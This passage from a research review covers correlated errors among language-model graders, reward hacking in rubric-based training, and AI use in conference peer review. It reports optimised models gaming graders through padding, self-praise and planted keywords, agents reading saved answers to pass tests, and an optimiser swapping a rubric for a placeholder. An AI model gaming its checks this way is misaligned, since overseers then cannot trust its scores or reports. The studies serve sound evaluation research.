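Some of this shared error may arise because the models apply a stricter meaning of "contradiction" than most people do. The texts are often ambiguous, and on items that every grader got wrong, about half of the mistakes were answers of "contradiction" when most people chose something else. But ambiguity cannot explain all of the shared error, since the effective number of independent votes was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks, but this estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable.

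Studying the scores more closely also cannot reveal an error that all the graders share equally. If five graders each give an application 8 out of 10, the application might deserve 8, or it might deserve 5 and every grader overrated it by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between graders, so graders with a large shared error can still agree closely and seem reliable. To find the shared error, an assessor needs an outside check, such as a sample of trusted labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

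### When a mixed panel is worth having

A panel worth few independent votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven model families with three prompts each to check product facts for Amazon. Given a product description, each of the 21 set-ups decided whether a stated fact, such as the colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell. The set-ups' errors correlated at 0.36, which makes the 21 worth about 2.6 independent votes, close to Kohli's figure, but no single set-up beat the panel.

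Different families also helped more than different prompts. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. An expert audited 100 items on which all 21 set-ups had agreed and overturned none of them.

These accuracy figures favour the panel somewhat. The researchers accepted most labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with them, and then used those labels to score the panel. The audit is stronger evidence, although a sample of 100 with no errors could still come from a set with an error rate of 2 or 3%. The task probably explains much of the difference from Kohli's results. The product description usually contains the answer, so a careful reader needs little outside knowledge or judgement.

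Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers on tasks with checkable answers. Combining models rarely beat the single best one. When the models were matched in quality, though, a varied set beat repeated answers from one model. A varied set of graders therefore seems worth using if it doesn't require adding weaker ones.

Chen also warns that the average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and some of them may have faulty answer keys, which would look the same as a mistake shared by every model. The figure is therefore better treated as a warning than as a precise rate.

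Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to get different mistakes. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

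Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer another way to choose. They collected responses from 38 models to open-ended prompts and compared them using file-compression software, because two responses with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the similarity that length and the mix of characters would explain, which left a measure of how differently two models compose their answers.

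Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but panels of five chosen using this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable panels. This is a useful gain because the method needs no marked examples, though most of the shared error remains.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

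Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

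Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of about 5.5 percentage points in shared wrong answers, while coming from the same company was associated with an increase of 2.2 points.

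The researchers also tested how this affects grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Each grader also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

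Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will have the same result, right or wrong, on 82% of two-option questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore take the agreement beyond chance and divide it by the most that was possible:

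Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Among 130 models, more capable ones were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice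 version.

Two models' errors can become more similar while fewer errors go undetected. Suppose each model's false-pass rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the correlation of their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula for false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 8.8% to 3.1%, so the combined system is safer. But the second model now repeats 62% of the first one's mistakes, up from 44%, which makes it less useful as a check.

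It is unclear whether the trend has continued. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and later work points in different directions:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events push every forecaster's error in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 is probably bad luck and not a common flaw.
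- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 when 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds almost no relation between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, at 0.12. These were the two best models in the test. The weaker ones clustered tightly, with an average of 0.90.

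The last result is the opposite of what one would expect from the trend, but it concerns a single pair. These studies also measure correlation differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. An assessor can't assume that a correlation measured on one task will hold for another.

### When the grader checks another model's work

Most of this evidence comes from models answering the same questions separately. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested a more relevant case, in which one model grades another's answers. They used 21 models as both writers and graders on nine sets of problems, and measured how much a grader improves the results when the writer keeps trying until the grader accepts an answer.

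Suppose a writer gets 60 out of 100 answers right. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones will accept 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the grader instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, only 66% of accepted answers are right, and the gain shrinks to 6 points.

Models gained least from grading their own answers, somewhat more from a grader in the same family, and most from a grader in another family. Graders accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the writer's. Models that were better at solving the problems also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

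One explanation is that the writer has already removed the mistakes it can recognise, so a second look by the same model may add little. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3, a family trained to reason at length. However, the comparison involves different answers. A strong model's own wrong answers probably come from harder questions than a weak model's, and this may explain part of the difference, as it did for much of the apparent self-preference in older studies.

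In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) avoided this problem by having different graders judge the same answer. They took questions with source passages and secretly changed one fact in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same three models then graded every answer against the original passages.

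On answers that contained the planted error, the model that wrote the answer caught it about as often as the other two did. The difference was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. The difference varied by model, at −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, but nearly all of that variation arose because Gemini caught more planted errors regardless of which model wrote the answer. The study is good evidence that graders don't broadly tend to miss planted errors in their own model's answers.

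This is compatible with the evidence for shared error. The planted mistakes came from the altered passages, not from the writer model's own errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the same model to repeat them when grading. The graders could also check the work against the original passages. A grader that would itself wrongly answer that a trial needs 50 participants can still detect that an application gives 50 where the source gives 80. Without the source, it could only compare the application with its own wrong answer. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that graders helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

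The comparison measures only whether the writer's own model misses more errors than the other two do, so an error that all three miss does not affect the result. Kohli's panel could have a serious problem with shared error and still show a difference of zero.

Another of Selvam and Ghosh's findings may point towards shared error. On answers that avoided the planted mistake, the writer's own model raised fewer objections than the other two (a difference of −4.3 points, interval −6.6 to −2.0). The researchers do not regard this as leniency. They reviewed 25 objections that their labels had counted as false alarms and found that 22 identified some other real error in the answer. But if most such objections are justified, a model that raises fewer of them is probably missing some of its own unplanted mistakes, the kind that a writer and grader would be expected to share. This is only a hint,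 because the review was small and had a single adjudicator. A firmer test would use the same design on errors that the writers made unprompted, with and without a source for the grader to consult.

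## What happens when a model is trained to please a model grader?

A grader that wrongly accepts a few answers does limited harm if it grades each answer once, but it can do much more when its scores determine what the writer produces next. AI developers use scores this way to train models for tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice. The writer drafts answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An applicant who revises a proposal until a grader scores it highly does something similar on a small scale.

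### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples below apply them to a model writer and a model grader.

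| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also favours errors in the score | An applicant submits the top-scoring draft of twenty. It is a good draft, but the grader also overrated it. |
| Extremal | The score tracks quality over the usual range but not beyond it | Among answers of ordinary length, longer ones are more complete, so the grader favours length. The writer learns to produce answers ten times as long, mostly padding. |
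| Causal | The writer changes something that usually accompanies quality, but quality stays the same | Careful researchers tend to discuss their study's limitations, so the grader gives credit for this. The writer adds a limitations section to every paper, and the research is no more careful than before. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the score | An applicant finds out which grader a funder uses and has the writer tailor the text to it, as some authors do with papers for AI reviewers. |

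Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable, because no measure is exact. It is also fairly mild, as a simple calculation shows.

### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

Score = true quality + grader bias + noise

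Bias is the credit a grader consistently gives for things that don't make the work better, such as a flattering tone. A writer can learn to exploit it. Noise, such as the difference between two scores a grader gives the same text on different occasions, has no pattern for the writer to exploit.

Suppose a writer produces 100 drafts. Quality and bias vary independently between drafts, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise. The highest score will be about 3.5 on average, and only half of it will be quality. The expected split follows from the variances:

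Expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of bias)

An applicant who could see true quality would choose a draft with a quality of about 2.5. Choosing by score gives about 1.8, which is roughly 70% of the possible improvement over a random draft. However, the applicant will think the chosen draft is twice as good as it is.

In this example, adding drafts never lowers the winner's expected quality. With 10,000 drafts, the winning draft's score rises to about 5.4 and its quality to about 2.7. But quality can fall if the grader occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose one draft in 1,000, otherwise average, contains a phrase for which the grader adds 10 points. The winner's expected quality then drops from about 1.6 with 100 drafts to about 1.0 with 1,000, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the phrase. *On Goodhart's law, with an application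 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the frequency of extreme errors determines whether heavy optimisation is useless or harmful.

### Why more training can make the work worse

Selection can only choose among drafts that the writer already produces. Training changes the writer, so traits the grader prefers in one batch become more common in the next. A writer that starts with 300-word answers will almost never produce one of 3,000 words, but training can get it there in small steps. At that length, the grader may still prefer longer answers even when they are no more complete, and each extra sentence could add a false claim.

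If a change to the writer raises its score by 0.3 points through the grader's bias and lowers it by 0.1 through worse quality, the score rises by 0.2 overall, and training reinforces the change. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses "amplification" for the part of this process in which a grading error that rarely mattered for the original model's output becomes common after optimisation.

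Researchers had measured the effect well before rubric training became popular. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they had a large model that outputs scores stand in for people. They trained smaller graders to imitate it and then optimised a writer against those, both by choosing the best of many drafts and by reinforcement learning (training on rewards). The reference score from the large model first rose and then fell, even as the writer got better at pleasing the small graders. When the researchers chose the best of many drafts, the reference score followed this curve:

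Gain in reference score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is how far optimisation has moved the writer's output from its starting point, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the harm builds up. The gain peaks when d reaches α/2β and disappears at α/β. Larger graders and more training data generally delayed or reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. It also occurred when they only selected among drafts, so real graders' errors are evidently less well behaved than those in the 100-draft example.

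### Training against a rubric, step by step

Developers now often replace the single score with a rubric, in the hope that explicit criteria will be harder to exploit. A typical procedure works like this:

1. The developer collects questions and gives each one a rubric, often written by another model. For a medical question, the criteria might be "names the drug interaction" (5 points), "advises seeing a doctor" (3 points) and "uses clear language" (2 points).
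2. The writer produces a group of answers to the question, often 8 or 16.
3. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
4. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 7/10, or 0.7.
5. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, this answer has an advantage of 2.
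6. The algorithm adjusts the writer's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

Each round is one training step, and a run takes hundreds of them. The writer can earn undeserved reward if the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the answer meets every criterion but is poor in some way that the rubric doesn't mention.

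### What the writers learned

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested the two problems separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit but all three panel models rejected.

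With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credit that the panel judged undeserved rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The undeserved credit was split about equally among answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that left the grader to infer the required point, and answers that covered the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

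A better grader did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the writer trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. After training, the answers were longer and contained more false claims. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

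The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the researchers ran each configuration once. Still, model graders are better known for favouring long answers than for penalising them, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing.

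In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, both graders' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

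Wang and colleagues list earlier training runs in which writer models also learned to use a flattering tone and praise themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which writer models added long evaluations of their own answers, which misled graders into marking the rubric's criteria as met.

Wang and colleagues planted such habits one at a time to study them. They trained a Qwen3 4B writer with a Qwen3.5 27B grader and added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The writer learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and task, starting after about 100 steps for the favoured words and more than 450 for self-praise. It was quicker to exploit features that already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because ordinary training was making them more common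 anyway. The writer trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a writer trained without the bonus. Because the researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus, the experiment doesn't show how common such biases are in real graders.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a grader's flaws a writer would exploit first. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the untrained writer produced it by how often the grader accepted it. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the grader's acceptance rate alone gave the right prediction in only 6. The reference in this study was a rule-based program, not a model, and it checked the mathematics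 answers against known solutions.

The writer exploited the grader only on hard problems, and the formula for advantage explains why. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six pass, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces a worthless answer very strongly if the grader passes it on a hard problem. The writer rarely produced worthless answers unprompted, so the researchers first trained it to produce some. Writers without this preparation did not exploit the grader in 300 steps.

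The result gives a reason to expect more reward hacking when the writer and grader are alike. If both favour a certain style, the writer will produce it often and the grader will accept it too readily, so both factors will be high. Lyu and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it, and none of these training studies compared a related grader with an unrelated one of equal accuracy. The two models don't have to belong to the same family for reward hacking to occur, since it also appeared in Mahmoud's and Yang's runs, which paired a Qwen writer with an OpenAI grader.

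### Agents and graders from one family

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of experiments in 2026 in which every agent and grader belonged to one proprietary model family. The models' weights stayed fixed, but an optimiser model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score, mostly on tasks such as finding contract clauses that broke company policy.

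In one test, a grader compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. After finding that the grader favoured certain terms, the optimiser had the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

Other failures had less to do with the grader's preferences. Agents scored 100% on a contract test by reading saved answers from earlier runs, and 68.1% once Wahi removed access to the files. In another test, the optimiser was supposed to make a code grader agree more closely with expert scores, but it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text without scores, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the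 system adopted the placeholder.

Some of the gains were real. On the largest test, with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 cases kept back. This is good evidence that the agent hadn't just memorised cases, but weaker evidence that its work had improved. A model grader also scored the 19 cases, so an agent that had learned what the grader scores highly would do better on those too.

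Wahi acknowledges the study's limits. It covered a single model family, so Wahi cannot tell whether the faults belong to that family or to model graders in general, and it had no outside grader for comparison. Most tests had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. A model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code directories. Wahi recorded failures as they came up, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

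### Remedies tried in training

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, which requires knowing when to stop. The training grader's score can't show this because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the writer the rubric while it answers, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the writer learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score.

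Yang, Guo and colleagues tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Within a step, every answer to a question is graded on the same remaining criteria, so no single trick works every time. For the 8B writer, dropping half the criteria raised the average score from Claude over steps 400 to 600 by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The largest medical gain across all model sizes was 3 points. The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Peak scores were similar with and without it, so a developer who can tell when to stop training probably gains little from it. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

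Random dropping cannot add a requirement that the rubric lacks, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious such gaps can be. Eleven models wrote rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question demanded a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer written to exploit that rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. Attacks of this kind succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 of the harder tasks, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a list of what the evidence did and did not support, but someone has to prepare that list beforehand.

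*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training starts. One agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. Another agent revises the rubric to catch the defect, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Writers trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. This seems more promising than random dropping, because it changes what the rubric rewards. But all the agents in the main rubric comparison used the same model, so a defect that the model doesn't detect would probably still go uncaught after every round.

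Using several graders reduces errors that differ between them. In the 100-draft example, suppose five graders score each draft and their biases correlate at 0.4. Together they are about as accurate as 1.9 independent graders, and the quality of the winning draft rises from about 1.8 to 2.0. Any number of further graders would raise it only to about 2.1, below the 2.5 that someone who sees quality directly would get.

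Afrin and Shihab prove that if graders rarely make very large errors, the expected amount by which the winning draft's score overstates its quality grows slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts. This guarantee no longer holds if the search itself makes the graders' errors worse, which training may well do. The weak and strong graders in Mahmoud's study also made the same kinds of mistakes, so combining them might not solve much of the problem.

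A writer cannot persuade a fixed programmatic check. In Wahi's system, a program rejects any change that adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files, or breaks the required output format, even if the model grader would approve it. After each accepted change, the system reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. In about 50 rounds, it undid six changes that the model grader had approved, one of which had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

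These checks catch only what their author anticipated. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the agent that filled its explanations with favoured terms, because doing so raised the pass rate. Wahi therefore also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

### When the reference is also a model

To say that quality fell, researchers need a measure of quality other than the training grader's score. In most of these studies, that measure came at least partly from another model.

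| Study | Writer | Training grader | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 models | Small scoring models | A larger scoring model of the same series |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | Qwen3 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 with a planted bonus | Qwen3.5 without the bonus |
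| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Seven open models | Program that checks known answers |
| Wahi | One proprietary family | The same family | Human labels, and model labels for most of the code test |

A model used as a reference can miss the damage if it shares the training grader's biases. In one of Wang's runs, the score of the writer that learned to praise itself fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of verifiable instructions. But on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, the same writer scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of a writer trained without the bonus.

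The choice of reference can also change the measured rate of exploitation. Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores for 45 tasks the same and changed only the set-up of the model that judged whether an answer was honest. The three set-ups gave exploitation rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

Changes over time within one study are more trustworthy than absolute rates like these. As Yang, Guo and colleagues argue, a reference grader that is always too strict lowers the whole curve but can't by itself make it rise and then fall. They accept that this argument fails if the reference grader becomes less accurate as the writer's style changes. Mahmoud and colleagues offer some further reassurance, because each member of their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

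Researchers may mistake random errors in a model reference for errors by the graders. If the reference underrates an answer by one point, every training grader seems to overrate it by one point. Afrin and Shihab prove that such noise looks exactly like an error that all the graders share. They recommend using two references whose errors have unrelated causes, such as an exact program and a model that took no part in training. No exact program can judge a grant proposal or most medical advice, so for those the second reference would probably have to be human ratings of a sample.

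## What has happened in scientific peer review?

Some conferences publish their peer reviews and scores, which lets researchers compare human and AI judgements of the same work. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where conferences review full papers and can matter as much for a career as journals do. The most useful source is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which also publishes the papers it rejects. Three or four reviewers usually score each paper from 1 to 10. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, then reads the reviews and recommends a decision.

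### How many reviews do models write?

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*). It labelled 43% as entirely human and the rest as human text with some AI editing (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*).

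The detector is good at telling fully AI-generated reviews from fully human ones. Pangram says its detector labelled none of the 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. It caught 98.3% of the reviews that a model had written alone and flagged none of the human ones, although its training data may have included those human reviews. Of the human reviews that a model had only polished, it labelled 3.1% as AI-written. The researchers therefore warn that the 21% probably includes some reviews that people partly wrote.

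Polishing can account for only a small part of the 21%. Even if a model had polished all the other reviews at the conference, correcting for the 3.1% error would lower the share only to about 19%. A harder problem is that the label describes who wrote the words, and someone else may have judged the paper. For example, a reviewer may read the paper, write ten lines of notes and have a model expand them into a page.

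Baumann and colleagues also checked the detector's labels against 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated. The detector had labelled 50 of them as fully AI-generated. This somewhat supports the labels, though authors could have run a detector themselves before complaining.

Newer figures come from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which collected its reviews in early 2026. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the same company's detector on a sample. It classed 52% of reviews as human-written for papers under a ban on AI use, and 37% for papers where the conference allowed limited help. The remaining reviews were AI-generated or mixed, so the closest ICLR figure is the 43%, not the 21%. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. That is lower than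 the detector's figures imply, perhaps because reviewers who broke the rule were less willing to answer.

Authors use models too. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, ran the detector on 969 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, submitted in 2026. In 28% of them, it found AI-generated text in every passage it examined. The detector classed only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, so how often a model both writes and grades the work probably depends heavily on the type of paper.

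### Apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, asked whether reviewers who use AI are kinder to authors who use it. They examined more than 125,000 pairings of a paper with a review, from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They estimated the AI-written share of each text from its word frequencies, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. These are the average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

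| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this difference. The difference is consistent with favouritism, but it may also reflect paper quality, because the AI-assisted reviews and the other reviews were of different papers.

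To remove this problem, Sharma and colleagues looked only at the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, and compared the scores within each paper. Scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human papers. The extra gain for AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.10 points, down from 0.38, and may be due to chance (p = 0.058).

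Leniency towards weak papers could explain the remaining difference. The researchers used the score from one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. When that score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap disappeared as the measured quality rose.

In this sample, 52% of AI-assisted papers were in the lowest quality group, compared with 28% of human papers. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group, whoever wrote it, AI-assisted papers will gain on average about 0.11 points more than human papers (0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28)). That is about the size of the remaining difference, so leniency toward weak papers could explain it without favouritism toward AI-assisted papers.

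Some favouritism may still exist for papers of middling quality, whose acceptance is most in doubt. When the researchers compared different papers within each quality group, AI-assisted papers in the middle groups gained about an extra 0.5 points from AI-assisted reviews. The stricter comparison, between reviews of the same paper, showed no clear effect in the middle groups, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers from those groups and could have missed a modest effect.

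The leniency could come from the models or from the people who choose to use them. To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR papers by itself. It gave nearly all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. Compared with human reviewers, it seemed 0.63 points more lenient toward AI-assisted papers than toward human ones. But a grader that gave every paper 6.5 would seem about a point more lenient toward AI-assisted papers, because human reviewers score those papers about a point lower. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may spread their scores more. The much smaller leniency in real AI-assisted reviews suggests that most reviewers did not just copy a model's score.

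A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found no effect on scores, but it was a weak test of this leniency. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned willing reviewers to either the ban or the policy that allowed limited help. Average scores for the same papers differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale. However, the detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written in the first group and 35% in the second, so the policy changed the type of only about one review in eight. With so few reviews changed, an effect as small as the one at ICLR would be almost impossible to detect. Reviewers reported a larger difference in AI use between the groups, but much of that use was for polishing text or understanding the paper, which may not affect scores.

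### Papers that a model wrote from start to finish

The AI-assisted papers in that study mostly had human authors who used some AI text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a simulation, *LLM-REVal*, to test papers written entirely by models. Its current version uses graders from 2026. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had two DeepSeek models write a new paper on the same topic as each one. Three graders then scored both sets, and the simulation accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

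| Grader | Human papers | AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

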